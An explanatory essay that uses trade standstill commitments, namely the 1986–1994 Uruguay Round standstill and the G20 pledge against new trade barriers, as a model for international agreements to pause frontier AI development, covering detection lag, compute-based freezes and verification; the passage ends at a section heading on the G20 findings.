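# Trade standstill commitments as a model for pausing frontier AI

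## What a standstill commitment is and what it would mean for AI

A standstill commitment is a promise by governments not to introduce new trade barriers of a stated kind after a set date. Existing barriers may stay. Governments mostly make such promises while they negotiate over something larger, so that no one restricts trade further or gains bargaining power by adding barriers before the talks finish. For example, the ministers who opened the Uruguay Round of world trade talks promised in GATT's *Punta del Este Declaration* (1986) not to take trade measures that would improve their negotiating positions. (GATT, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, is the 1947 treaty that the World Trade Organization, or WTO, is based on.) Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some technology executives have proposed a similar step for artificial intelligence, in which competing companies or countries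 would stop at a stated level of development while they work out how to go further safely.

### Trade terms

A standstill usually starts on the day governments give the undertaking, according to Goode's *Dictionary of Trade Policy Terms* (2003). They often combine it with a rollback, a commitment to remove existing barriers. In a truce, by contrast, two named opponents that have already imposed or announced tariffs on each other suspend some of them for a limited time. Either side can bring them back when the time runs out.

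A moratorium is an agreed period in which nobody does a particular thing at all. In 1998, WTO members adopted one on customs duties for electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software. No country was charging such duties at the time, so the moratorium amounted to a standstill commitment to keep them at zero.

Every standstill needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters a great deal for tariffs. Each WTO member has agreed to maximum rates on the products it imports, called bound tariffs. The rates it actually charges are its applied tariffs. The World Bank's *Types of Tariffs* calls the gap between the two the "binding overhang". *Navigating through Tariff Waters*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a government can raise an applied rate to the bound rate without breaching any WTO obligation. A country with a bound tariff of 20% on bicycles that charges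 only 5% could therefore quadruple its tariff overnight. If it had promised a standstill at applied rates, which is stricter than WTO law, even an increase to 6% would break the promise. A standstill worded as "no measures that violate WTO rules" would still allow the full increase to 20%.

The gaps are large but very uneven. *Understanding import tariffs under WTO law* (Grieger, 2025), a note for the European Parliament, gives simple averages across all goods for 2022. India's bound tariffs averaged 50.8% and its applied tariffs 18.1%; for Brazil the figures were 31.4% and 11.1%. The European Union averaged 5.1% on both. A standstill at applied rates would have removed India's and Brazil's freedom to raise their average tariff almost threefold, while barely constraining the EU. Governments with a large overhang also have reason to keep it for negotiations since, as CSIS points out, they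 can demand concessions for lowering a ceiling they were not using.

If a member exceeds its bound rate, other members can take it to dispute settlement, and if it does not bring the tariff back down, they can seek compensation by raising their own tariffs. A standstill may have no such enforcement. Many are closer to what Goode calls best-endeavour undertakings, which are conditional promises to act or to consider acting. Even a government that keeps its tariff commitment may protect the same industry with a subsidy or a burdensome product standard. This is an example of displacement, in which a party pursues the forbidden aim by means that the commitment does not cover.

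### Why rivals escalate, and when a pledge enforces itself

No authority above governments can compel them to keep a trade agreement, so economists since the mid-1980s have modelled such agreements as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, as Buzard recounts in *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements and Lobbying*. In a single round, two countries each choose whether to keep a pledge or cheat. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs, with country A's first.

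| | B keeps the pledge | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the pledge** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint, where each gets 3, to open rivalry, where each gets 1. But A does better by cheating whatever B does. If B keeps the pledge, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by keeping it. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by holding back. B reasons the same way, so both cheat and get 1 each, even if neither is reckless or misinformed.

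Repeated interaction can deter cheating, because a country that cheats now can lose the other side's restraint later. How much it deters depends on how soon the other side finds out. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models this delay as a detection lag. The model here follows his but uses whole periods instead of continuous time.

Let R be the payoff per period from mutual restraint, T the payoff from cheating undetected, and P the payoff from open rivalry, with T > R > P. Let d be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a country multiplies a payoff for each period it has to wait. Let L be the number of periods it takes to detect a breach. Once a country discovers a breach, both it and the cheat abandon the pledge for good.

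A country that keeps the pledge for ever receives R in every period, which is worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).

A country that starts cheating now receives T for L periods and P in every period after that, which is worth

T(1 − d^L)/(1 − d) + P·d^L/(1 − d).

Restraint pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) leaves R ≥ T − d^L(T − P), and so

**d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

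The right side is the gain from cheating, T − R, as a share of the whole drop from successful cheating to open rivalry. The left side is the weight a would-be cheat gives today to the first period of punishment, and that weight shrinks as the lag grows.

With the table's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1) and a monthly d of 0.9, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If cheating goes unnoticed for six months, d^L is 0.53, which is above 0.5, and cheating is worth 28.7 in total, less than the 30 from keeping the pledge. If it goes unnoticed for seven months, d^L falls to 0.48 and cheating is worth 30.9. The pledge therefore holds only if the other side would find a breach within six months.

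That limit depends on the stakes. If successful cheating were worth 9 instead of 5, the other side would have to discover it within two months. If open rivalry were much worse, at −3 instead of 1, discovery within thirteen months would be enough. The same is true with the original payoffs and a discount factor of 0.95. A discount factor of 0.9 reduces a payoff a year away to 28% of its value, which may seem impatient, but it can also account for doubt about whether the arrangement will survive. A government that discounts by 5% a month and sees a 5% monthly chance that the pledge collapses for unrelated reasons has a combined discount factor of about 0.9.

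Fearon counts response time as well as detection time in the lag. In the example, finding a breach after four months does little good if the government then takes three more to act. A government that is likely to forgive after a few months also deters less than one that would abandon the agreement permanently, which is the harshest form of simple retaliation, so it needs faster detection. Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because two countries that each expect the other to cheat will still both cheat.

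The condition rests on two assumptions. The first is that the contest has no known last round. If both sides know that a pledge ends for good in December, neither can be punished in January for cheating in December, so neither has a reason for restraint in December. That removes the reason for restraint in November, and so on back to the start. A pledge with an end date can avoid this problem if both sides think renewal is likely. The second assumption is that no single breach settles the contest. A country that discovers a hidden tariff has lost some export sales, but it can still raise its own tariffs in response. Retaliation stops working, as Fearon notes, when a move shifts bargaining power so far that the victim's later response no longer hurts. In AI, the worry is a breakout, meaning a secret or open advance past the frozen level to gain a lead. The response window is the time the other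 side has to act before it can no longer recover.

The parties must also agree on what to freeze before there is anything to enforce. Fearon finds that governments that care about the distant future find an agreement easier to keep but bargain harder over its terms, because they expect to live with them for longer. He also shows that, between equally powerful states, lopsided agreements are harder to sustain, since the side with the worse deal has more reason to renege. A standstill fixes whatever inequality exists on its starting date, so the leader in a technology will usually find that date more attractive than the follower does.

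Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma is disputed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly all economically relevant work. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and varies how bad each state believes a loss of control would be. If the states believe the harm would be small relative to the prize, racing is the only stable outcome. If they believe it would be greater, there is a range in which each state would rather pause if the other pauses, and races only for fear of being left behind. In the notation above, T has fallen below R, so a state does not gain from breaching a pause, however long the breach stays hidden. The remaining problem is trust, because each government needs evidence that its rival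 sees the danger in the same way. Much of the disagreement about an AI pause is over which of these situations the United States and China are in, and that depends on what their leaders believe about the risk.

### What a freeze on AI would cover

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Developers set the weights through a computation called a training run, which adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs improve. The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection. Later stages improve the model at particular tasks.

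All of this takes compute, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) defines as the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory uses. Engineers count the work done in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would complete about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days of continuous use. Half as many chips would take 200 days.

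Deployment means putting a trained model to use, whether the developer releases it to the public or only lets its own staff use it. Internal use matters because AI models now help with AI research. It also complicates inspection. Gan points out that a laboratory's chips can serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research, so an inspector who finds a data centre running at full load does not yet know which of these it is doing.

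A freeze, the AI counterpart of a standstill, could apply to training or deployment. Under a freeze on training scale, developers would not carry out training runs above a stated amount of compute. The best-known early proposal, an open letter of March 2023, called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. It is hard to check how powerful a system will be before it exists, but a developer can calculate the FLOP of a planned run in advance. Under a freeze on deployment, developers could keep training models but could not release any beyond a stated level or use them internally.

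Gan distinguishes the hazard of keeping a model of a given ability in use, which builds up month by month, from the hazard of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. A freeze on training scale mainly addresses the second hazard. A freeze on deployment keeps the first from growing, but it leaves finished, more capable weights on a server, where someone could steal them or, if the agreement fails, deploy them within days.

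The trade distinctions mostly carry over to AI. If the largest training run so far used 10^26 FLOP and governments set the limit at 10^27, developers would have a tenfold overhang and could keep increasing the size of their runs for some time without breaking the commitment. Displacement would occur if developers made models more capable without a larger training run. Rollback transfers badly, because a parliament can repeal a tariff but no government can recall model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

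The sharpest disagreement is over verification, or how one party checks that another is keeping its commitment. Muhammad Amir, in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs), doubts that Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was honouring it, or that Beijing would pause while American firms led. He argues that inspectors cannot examine a model as they would a reactor, and prefers restraints that benefit each side whatever the other does, such as human control over lethal force. In the terms of the condition, he thinks the detection lag is too long for any pledge to survive. The AI Futures Project, in a plan that Gan uses as his example, argues instead that inspectors could count chips, audit data centres and confine training to audited sites. Amir is right that software is hard to inspect, but large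 training runs still need a lot of hardware, housed in buildings that use a lot of power. How much that shortens the lag is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between training and deployment.

Four questions put trade promises and AI proposals on the same footing:

- What did the parties freeze, and at what baseline? The answer determines the overhang and the room for displacement.
- Who watched, and how quickly could they find a breach? This is L.
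- What did a breach cost the party that committed it? A cheat who expects the others to carry on as before has little to fear from discovery.
- How did the commitment end? Some lapse on schedule because the parties have agreed on something better, and others because nobody would pay the price of renewal.

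## The Uruguay Round standstill, 1986–1994

Governments had made a general standstill promise once before the Uruguay Round, and then disagreed about what it meant. In GATT's ministerial declaration of November 1982, members promised to refrain from "taking or maintaining" any measure inconsistent with GATT rules, so the promise covered existing barriers as well as new ones. The European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, later said it regarded this as only a "best endeavours" commitment. Hamilton and Whalley (1988), in *Coalitions in the Uruguay Round*, describe the acrimony this caused.

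By the end of 1984 all the industrial countries wanted a new round of trade talks, but many developing countries did not. They thought the previous round, which ended in 1979, had left too much undone, and they feared pressure over services, intellectual property and investment. They also objected to barriers against their exports that broke GATT rules. They did not want to make concessions to get those barriers removed, because they were already entitled to their removal under the rules.

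In June 1986 ten developing countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, India, Nigeria and Yugoslavia, proposed a draft declaration that made new talks conditional on standstill and rollback. The terms appear in *MTNs in Goods, After Commitments on Standstill and Rollback* (1986) by Raghavan, a journalist who covered the negotiations from Geneva. Each government would make the standstill commitment at the highest level of its executive, with its legislature's backing where necessary, and notify GATT of it before the talks opened. Industrial countries would also phase out, within three years, any restrictions on developing countries' exports that had no basis in GATT rules.

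Other governments saw the draft as an attempt to block or slow the talks, according to Hamilton and Whalley, and it attracted little further support. Ministers instead worked from a text that a group of smaller industrial countries had developed with some developing countries. The Nordic countries, Austria and Switzerland had also proposed a standstill that April, according to SUNS (1986), the trade bulletin that carried Raghavan's reports.

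The final declaration included both commitments but changed their timing. They would take effect when the talks opened, and governments would have until the end of the talks to complete the rollback. The developing countries had therefore given up their strongest leverage, which was to refuse to start the talks.

### The three clauses

The Punta del Este Declaration committed each participant to three things from 20 September 1986.

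Governments promised not to introduce any trade-restricting or trade-distorting measure that broke GATT or the agreements negotiated under it. The promise added no new legal duties, but it made such measures subject to a new monitoring system. Governments could still raise tariffs up to the maximum rates they had committed to under GATT.

The standstill also limited import restrictions that GATT allowed, such as those imposed by countries short of foreign currency. A government could not go beyond what was necessary to deal with the specific situation. New Zealand relied on this clause when Canada tightened its dairy quotas. GATT's *Meeting on 21 June 1988* (1988), the minutes of the body that monitored the standstill, records New Zealand's argument that the legality of the quotas was not the real issue. The quotas covered imports worth less than C$1 million in total, and New Zealand could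 not see what problem required them.

Governments also promised not to take trade measures "in such a manner as to improve" their negotiating positions. Suppose a country charges a 10% tariff that it has never bound. It could raise the tariff to 20% just before the talks, then offer to return to 10% in exchange for a concession. Its trading partners would have made a concession only to restore the original tariff.

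The bargaining clause was hard to apply because it seemed to depend on a government's motives. Argentina complained that EEC export subsidies on beef sold to Venezuela improved the EEC's bargaining position. The EEC replied that it was only replacing about 6,000 tons of beef sold earlier, which Venezuela had refused to release on health grounds.

Negotiators later found a way to protect tariff bargaining without examining anyone's motives. GATT's *Mid-Term Meeting* (1989), the package participants agreed halfway through the Round, set the starting point for tariff cuts at the bound rate for bound tariffs and, for unbound tariffs, at the rate a country normally applied in September 1986. A government that doubled an unbound tariff in 1987 would therefore get no credit for reversing the increase. Participants also agreed to recognise liberalisation since 1 June 1986, so a country would not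 lose bargaining power by cutting its tariffs early.

The standstill was to last until the "formal completion of the negotiations", which ministers expected within four years. Raghavan's *TNC Forwards to Ministers Square-Bracket-Studded Text* (1990) reported that in November 1990 the Philippines, speaking for the Asian countries, told other delegations it did not expect the negotiations to finish at the Brussels meeting the following month. The WTO's index of the Round's legal texts dates the negotiating committee's final decisions to 14 April 1994, so the pledge ran for more than seven and a half years.

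An open-ended pledge avoids the problem of a known last round. But governments had until the end of the talks to roll back their illegal trade barriers, so they could keep them longer whenever the talks overran.

### The Surveillance Body

The Declaration made both commitments "subject to multilateral surveillance" without specifying how this would work. Governments spent the next four months arguing about it.

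The United States said the commitments were political, not legal. Raghavan (1986) reports in *Uruguay Round* that the US ambassador wanted the monitoring body only to collate notifications and to leave any judgement to the Trade Negotiations Committee, which ran the Round and would seldom meet at a political level. The deputy US trade representative, Michael Smith, went further and called the pledge "independent of the liberalisation negotiations".

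The EEC's Paul Luyten disagreed, saying that GATT members had adopted the pledge as part of their decision to launch the talks on goods, according to Raghavan's *GATT CPs for Effective Surveillance of Commitments* (1986). Developing countries argued that the ministers had made a political promise to do what the law already required, so calling it political did not weaken the duty. They also pointed out that every participant had agreed to surveillance.

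The practical question was whether a breach could hold up the rest of the Round. *U.S. Stand on Surveillance Blocs Progress* (Raghavan, 1986) reports that the United States would accept a "discussion" of complaints but not an "examination", and opposed a 30-day limit for dealing with them. It also opposed formally sending the committee's evaluations to the group negotiating on goods, apparently because other countries might use them to block the group's work. Raghavan's developing-country sources suspected that the Reagan administration was trying to avoid scrutiny of protectionist bills in a Congress newly under Democratic control. They opposed the administration in the dispute, so their account of its motives needs some caution.

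Most other governments refused to settle the negotiating plans until they had an agreement on surveillance, and the talks missed their deadline of 19 December. Japan and Sweden proposed a compromise in January, which developing countries criticised as giving in to the United States, according to SUNS (1987). On 29 January participants adopted the surveillance procedure and the negotiating plans together. SUNS's *Surveillance Body Set Up on Standstill and Rollback* (1987) describes how complaints would proceed:

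1. Any participant could notify the GATT secretariat of a measure, whether its own or another country's.
2. The secretariat promptly circulated the notification to everyone, along with any explanation or further information.
3. The Surveillance Body, which was open to all participants, examined the measure in relation to the standstill. It met at least three times a year, and any member could request an urgent meeting.
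4. The body sent a record of its discussion to the Trade Negotiations Committee, with a copy to the group negotiating on goods.
5. Every six months the committee evaluated how well governments were keeping the commitments and how this was affecting the talks.

The United States had lost the argument over the word "examine", but its position largely prevailed in practice. The body had no power to rule on a complaint. The EEC's delegate, Tran Van-Thinh, told its June 1987 meeting that it was neither a court nor a tribunal (Raghavan, *Standstill Violations Could Hurt Uruguay Round Negotiations*, 1987). If the two sides disagreed and GATT members had not already found the measure illegal, the minutes noted the difference of opinion. In October 1988, a draft report by the chairman attributed the body's failure to reach conclusions to the argument that the commitments were political (Raghavan,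 *Rollback "Understandings" So Far a Dead Letter*, 1988).

The body had little difficulty finding out about new barriers, because customs officers have to apply a tariff or quota openly and foreign exporters notice it at once. An agenda item called "early warning" let governments raise measures that were not yet in force, and most participants found these discussions useful. At the June 1988 meeting, Canada said it had planned to object to a change in EEC import levies on buckwheat, millet and canary seed, but understood that the EEC had dropped the idea. The minutes do not record the EEC's reasons.

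### The complaints and their outcomes

By 21 June 1988 governments had made 21 standstill notifications, 17 from developed countries and four from developing ones. Only three concerned measures taken by developing countries. By the end of October the total was 23, brought by eleven participants against seven others, according to Raghavan's *"Way Forward Has to Be Found", Says Surveillance Body* (1988). More than two-thirds alleged a breach of the clause on illegal measures, and most of the rest relied on the bargaining clause.

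The accused governments usually admitted the measure and denied that the standstill applied. These are some of the exchanges in GATT's minutes and Raghavan's report of the June 1987 meeting:

| Measure | Complaint from | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| EEC subsidy for long-grain rice | United States | The programme was legal and involved only 40,000 hectares |
| Swiss price support for soybeans | United States | It was a domestic adjustment measure, not a trade measure |
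| Canadian support for white bean growers | United States | The underlying law dated from before September 1986 |
| EEC ban on growth hormones in farm animals | Canada | Consumers had a right to meat without residues |
| US exclusion of a type of machine tool from open government purchasing | EEC | The exclusion was not new, and it protected national security |
| Indonesian ban on exporting some tropical woods | EEC | The ban conserved forests |

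Some of these arguments were weak. Switzerland was offering its farmers about seven times the 1987 Rotterdam price for soybeans, which must have affected what they grew. But no one could rule on complaints, so even a poor defence was enough to leave one unresolved.

Three disputes had clearer outcomes, at least in part. The first concerned two American charges, a discriminatory tax on imported petroleum and a customs fee of 0.22% of the value of imports. The EEC argued that the fee was far higher than the cost of processing the goods. GATT dispute panels, which unlike the Surveillance Body could rule on legality, found against both charges, and GATT's governing Council adopted the rulings. In June 1988 Mexico was still complaining that the United States had not complied. By November, Raghavan reports, the administration had asked Congress to change the law on the customs fee, but on the petroleum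 tax it was discussing compensating its main trading partners and leaving the law as it was.

In the second dispute, the United States complained about a Greek ban on almond imports. Greece lifted the ban from 29 April 1988, American shipments got through, and the United States withdrew its notification. The EEC presented this as evidence that surveillance worked. However, the United States had also begun formal dispute proceedings, so Greece had another reason to act. According to Raghavan, the chairman's draft report that October listed no breach that the Surveillance Body or the negotiating committee had put right.

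In the third, Chile complained that the EEC had stopped issuing import licences for its apples. The EEC also set quotas for all southern-hemisphere suppliers from 15 February to 31 August 1988. It called the measure temporary and legal. The United States replied that GATT allowed such quotas only to support limits on domestic production or to clear a temporary surplus, and that the EEC had neither. GATT members set up a panel in May, but other delegations expected its conclusions only after the quotas had expired. Everyone knew about the restriction from the start, so the detection time, in Fearon's terms, was close to zero. But the response time made the lag too long for Chile to get a ruling while it could still sell that season's crop.

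The pledge did not stop governments from threatening new measures either. In July 1988 Brazil protested that the United States planned to restrict some of its exports over alleged damage to the American pharmaceutical industry. GATT's *Sixth meeting* (1988), the minutes of the negotiating committee, records Brazil's argument that the threat would breach the standstill and was an attempt to coerce another participant. Brazil added that the list of possible targets could disrupt trade even before any restriction took effect. The American delegate called the plan a response to piracy of intellectual property. Intellectual property was also under negotiation, so the threat was close to what the bargaining clause was meant to prevent.

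At the same meeting, the Surveillance Body's chairman said that most of the measures governments had notified were still in force. The secretariat kept updating the list for years afterwards. GATT's *List of notifications and communications on standstill and rollback* (1991) was the twelfth revision.

### Why rollback failed

The rollback commitment was in some ways stronger than the standstill. Governments had to remove illegal barriers progressively and finish by the end of the Round, and they could not ask for GATT concessions in return. The January 1987 procedure required countries with such barriers to consult the countries affected and report their first undertakings by 31 December 1987.

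That date passed without any undertakings. By June 1988 governments had made 18 rollback requests, all but one of them to developed countries, and some had waited eight months for formal consultations to begin. When journalists pressed him, GATT's spokesman, David Woods, conceded that the rollback commitment had been a failure, and Raghavan (1988) took the headline *Rollback Commitment Has Been a Failure* from him.

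The EEC had made the only offer, which was conditional on contributions from others. It proposed to lift some import quotas for most countries but keep them for Japan and Eastern Europe, so quotas that had applied to everyone would now discriminate against a few. Japan calculated that it would face discriminatory quotas in 134 product categories, up from 131. Hungary estimated that the offer would end discrimination against 11,000 ECU of its exports (the ECU was the EEC's unit of account) but create or increase discrimination against 76,000 ECU. The EEC answered that it was making a political gesture and that its critics had offered nothing themselves.

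In June 1988, Brazil proposed a timetable to get the process moving. Governments would submit requests and offers by 31 July where possible, begin consultations by 31 August, and report undertakings by 15 October or explain why they had none. The Surveillance Body would then review the results before ministers met in December.

Brazil described the dates as targets, not deadlines, but its opponents still thought them unrealistic. They argued that the only agreed deadline was the end of the Round, and that the body had no mandate to take the "action necessary" that Brazil wanted after the review. The body did not adopt the plan. In October Brazil tried again with the dates left blank, asking only that the process take place in 1989. Raghavan reports that several industrial countries remained reluctant.

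According to the chairman's draft that month, no rollback undertakings had yet emerged. Shortly afterwards Japan notified the first rollback action, an end to its import allocation systems for certain farm products. Japan called this a partial response to the requests it had received and attached no conditions.

The mid-term review began in Montreal in December 1988 and finished in Geneva in April 1989. Ministers affirmed their determination to honour both commitments and urged governments to say "how and when" they would remove illegal barriers. They asked the negotiating committee to make a substantive evaluation in July 1989, but they did not adopt Brazil's timetable or set a date for removing any barrier.

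In agriculture, participants agreed not to raise farm support or import barriers above current levels until December 1990, and to report on compliance every six months. A country complied on imports if each product had at least as much access to its market in 1989 and 1990 as it had on average in 1987 and 1988. Developing countries did not have to take part. This freeze had a numerical baseline, which the general standstill lacked, and it covered legal measures as well as illegal ones. Governments had begun to submit notifications by December 1989, according to SUNS (1989).

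### What the standstill achieved, and for whom

It is hard to say how many barriers the pledge prevented. GATT's 96 members filed only 23 complaints in two years, but they had little reason to file complaints that could not lead to a ruling. Raghavan notes that several international organisations, including GATT itself, reported that protectionist measures proliferated after 1986. Some governments replied that world trade was growing and that countries had liberalised on their own initiative. These reports and replies do not show what would have happened without a standstill.

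The more convincing benefits were modest. Governments had to explain new measures to their trading partners, sometimes before adopting them, and the September 1986 base date removed one incentive to raise tariffs during the talks. Rulings came about because governments took disputes to panels. Uruguay complained in June 1988 that countries were increasingly turning to panels because this seemed to be the only way to get results. At Montreal, ministers recommended improvements to the dispute settlement procedure, to apply on a trial basis from January 1989 (GATT, 1988).

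The main penalty for breaking the standstill was supposed to be damage to the Round itself. Tran warned in 1987 that if others ignored the commitment, the EEC could "block all or any part of the negotiations". Other governments had already used this kind of threat, holding up the negotiating plans to get a surveillance procedure. But once the talks were under way, blocking them over a bean subsidy would have hurt the complainant far more than the subsidy did. A government that added one small barrier could reasonably expect the others to keep negotiating. The G20 governments later faced a similar problem with their 2008 pledge.

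Uruguay's deeper complaint was about existing barriers. It said that ministers had agreed to rollback because countries that broke GATT rules had gained an advantage over those that obeyed them. Suppose one country has illegal quotas on 100 products and another has none. A standstill stops both from adding more but leaves the first with its 100. If the first can then demand concessions for removing them, its violations also give it bargaining power in the negotiations. The Declaration prohibited such demands, but according to Raghavan's sources, American delegates had said during the preparations that they would expect something in return for any rollback.

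Developing countries had a further grievance. Brazil had extended its import restrictions because it was short of foreign currency, and it considered this its right under GATT. In 1987 the United States and the EEC insisted that the Surveillance Body could still examine whether Brazil had gone too far. The standstill could therefore bring a poor country's use of a legal exception under scrutiny while richer countries kept older, illegal restrictions. A country behind in AI could similarly object to a freeze that preserved its rival's lead.

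This is a stronger argument for rollback than against a standstill. Smaller economies have little power to retaliate against new barriers in large markets, so they had good reason to want a promise that there would be no more. Brazil itself relied on that promise when the United States threatened its exports. But Brazil and Uruguay could not get an earlier deadline for the larger traders to remove their existing barriers. Several industrial countries argued that a lack of progress on rollback should not delay the rest of the negotiations, but Uruguay told them that its readiness to make concessions elsewhere depended on that progress.

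## The G20 pledge against new trade barriers, from 2008

The G20 pledge had a precedent in the Trade Pledge of 1974, which members of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries) made after a steep rise in oil prices. They pledged to avoid new unilateral restrictions on imports, artificial support for exports and harmful export restrictions for one year. The declaration was explicitly not legally binding, and it left governments free to protect particular products under existing GATT rules as long as the oil crisis was not the reason. Ministers later renewed the pledge, and the leaders of six large economies backed its principles in the *Declaration of Rambouillet* (1975). But during the sharp downturn of the early 1980s, governments turned to other ways of limiting imports, mainly voluntary export restraints, according to *The Pre-Trump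 Buildup of Trade Discrimination*. Under these restraints, an exporting country agrees, usually under pressure, to limit its own sales, so the importing country needs no new tariff or quota.

### The wording and the renewals

The leaders of the G20, a group of nineteen large countries and the European Union, first met in Washington on 15 November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. They promised that for twelve months they would not raise new barriers to investment or trade, impose new export restrictions, or stimulate exports with measures that broke WTO rules. Finance officials rather than trade negotiators had drafted the declaration. Wolfe (2010) notes in a draft of *Did the protectionist dog bark?* that trade took up 132 of the declaration's 3,629 words, in a paragraph he found hard to parse.

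The pledge mentions WTO rules only in relation to export promotion. Taken literally, it also ruled out legal import barriers, including tariff increases up to the bound rate. Evenett (2011), in *Did WTO rules restrain protectionism during the recent systemic crisis?*, counts 85 WTO members whose bound tariffs on manufactured goods exceeded their applied tariffs by an average of at least six percentage points in 2006. They included Brazil, India, Indonesia and Turkey. By his figures, each could have matched the American Smoot-Hawley tariff increase of 1930 without breaking its WTO commitments.

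At their London summit in April 2009, the leaders extended the pledge to the end of 2010 and promised to correct any breaches promptly. They promised only to "minimise any negative impact on trade and investment" from the bailouts and stimulus packages that many of them were introducing. The pledge therefore ruled out a new tariff but allowed a cheap loan to a carmaker, as long as the government minimised the harm to other countries.

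By early 2009 the pledge already had a poor record. Markheim (2009), in *G-20 Summit*, cites a World Bank report from that March, which counted 47 protectionist measures that G20 members and other countries had introduced since the Washington meeting.

The leaders nevertheless kept extending the pledge: at Toronto in 2010 to the end of 2013, at Los Cabos in 2012 to the end of 2014, at St Petersburg in 2013 to the end of 2016, and at Hangzhou in 2016 to the end of 2018. Each extension came before the previous one ran out, so governments had little reason to treat any end date as final.

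That changed in March 2017, when the G20 finance ministers, meeting in Baden-Baden, left their usual promise to resist protectionism out of their statement because the new Trump administration would not accept it. They wrote only that they were working to strengthen the contribution of trade to their economies. In July the leaders restored part of the promise at Hamburg, agreeing to "continue to fight protectionism", but they did not repeat the standstill. They added that protectionism included "all unfair trade practices" and recognised the role of legitimate trade defence, which gave a government grounds for new duties against imports it considered unfair. Their statement from Buenos Aires in December 2018 did not mention protectionism, and the Hangzhou extension ran out at the end of that month. By then the United States and China had been raising tariffs on each other's goods for months.

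### The official reports

Pascal Lamy, then the WTO's director-general, set up a task force in October 2008 to track new trade measures. He had not consulted member governments, and some objected when he presented the first results. According to Wolfe's draft, Lamy thought discussing the new subsidies openly was better than risking a flurry of disputes. The London summit gave the work political backing by asking the WTO and other international bodies to report publicly every quarter. The WTO has since covered trade measures in the G20 reports, while the OECD and the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) have covered investment.

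Pedersen, Diakantoni and colleagues (2018), in *WTO Trade Monitoring Ten Years on*, describe how the WTO's staff, who include the four of them, compile the trade reports:

1. In March and September the director-general asks every member government to list its new measures, and gives it about a month to reply.
2. Throughout the year, staff search laws, customs notices, government websites, press reports and notifications to the WTO. They also accept information from one government about another.
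3. Staff send each entry back to the government responsible, which has about two weeks to verify it. The two sides often discuss the details.
4. Staff analyse the final list and publish it. If a government has not confirmed a measure, they mark the entry as unconfirmed.

A government therefore sees every entry about itself before publication. It cannot automatically remove one, and under the WTO's current guide to its methods, unconfirmed measures from reliable sources still count towards the totals. Subsidies have been an exception, and Pedersen and colleagues report that staff had to leave out several support programmes that governments "vigorously contested".

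The main count covers new restrictions on trade in goods, such as higher tariffs, quotas, export taxes and local-content rules. It excludes product standards, food safety rules and trade remedies. Trade remedies are extra duties that a government can impose after investigating underpriced imports, subsidised imports or a sudden surge in imports. Staff used to count the opening of such an investigation as a restriction. Some governments objected that these duties correct unfair practices by others, so staff now list trade remedies separately, and have done so in the G20 reports since 2017.

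Governments narrowed the exercise in other ways. In consultations in 2012, most insisted that any section on farm support use only what governments had notified, despite considerable evidence of new subsidies. Proposals to analyse the effects of measures on trade, or to identify measures that fell outside WTO obligations, failed. Delegations also decided not to list the countries that did not take part. The reports have never included rulings on whether a measure is legal, and Wolfe notes that they did not describe any measure as protectionist.

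Pedersen and colleagues conclude that a protectionist backlash had not materialised. From 2009 to 2016, WTO members introduced an average of 15 new restrictions a month, with peaks of 19 in 2011 and 22 in 2015. In each year from 2011 to 2015, the restrictions on imports covered more than $200 billion of trade, or 1.2% to 1.4% of world goods imports. These figures count all imports subject to a restriction, whether or not the restriction reduced them. G20 members imposed almost half of the restrictions and accounted for more than 80% of the trade covered.

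### Global Trade Alert

The Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of economists, launched Global Trade Alert in June 2009 with independent research institutes around the world. The British government and the World Bank were among its funders. Simon Evenett, an economist at the University of St. Gallen, coordinated it and wrote much of the criticism of the G20 that relies on its data, so insiders have assessed the work of both monitors.

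Evenett (2009), in *Global Trade Alert*, sets out a much broader test than the WTO's. It includes any government measure that discriminates against foreign exporters, investors, workers, owners of intellectual property or other commercial interests, whether or not WTO rules cover the measure. Tariffs, bailouts, visa restrictions and rules that public bodies must buy local goods can therefore all count.

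Since 2009 the Global Trade Alert team has relied mainly on published laws and official announcements, and by 2018 only 6.8% of its entries were based on non-official sources. Outsiders can report a suspicious measure, and governments have a right to reply to any entry about them, according to the team's report of late 2011. The team's own experts check its entries, whereas the WTO's staff send theirs to governments for verification.

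Each entry gets a colour. Red means a measure is in force and almost certainly discriminates against foreigners. Amber covers measures in force that probably discriminate, and announced measures that almost certainly would. Green means a measure helps foreign firms or makes no difference to them. The colour can change. An anti-dumping investigation, for example, starts as amber, then turns red if duties follow or green if they do not.

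The team also keeps adding to its figures for past years. By September 2009 it had found 77 discriminatory measures introduced worldwide in the first quarter of that year, and by November 2011 it had found 150 for the same quarter. Evenett's 2011 paper attributes such revisions to less transparent measures, which take longer to find and document. Subsidies could take years to detect, far longer than tariffs, unless affected firms and governments learned of them sooner from other sources.

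### The findings against the G20

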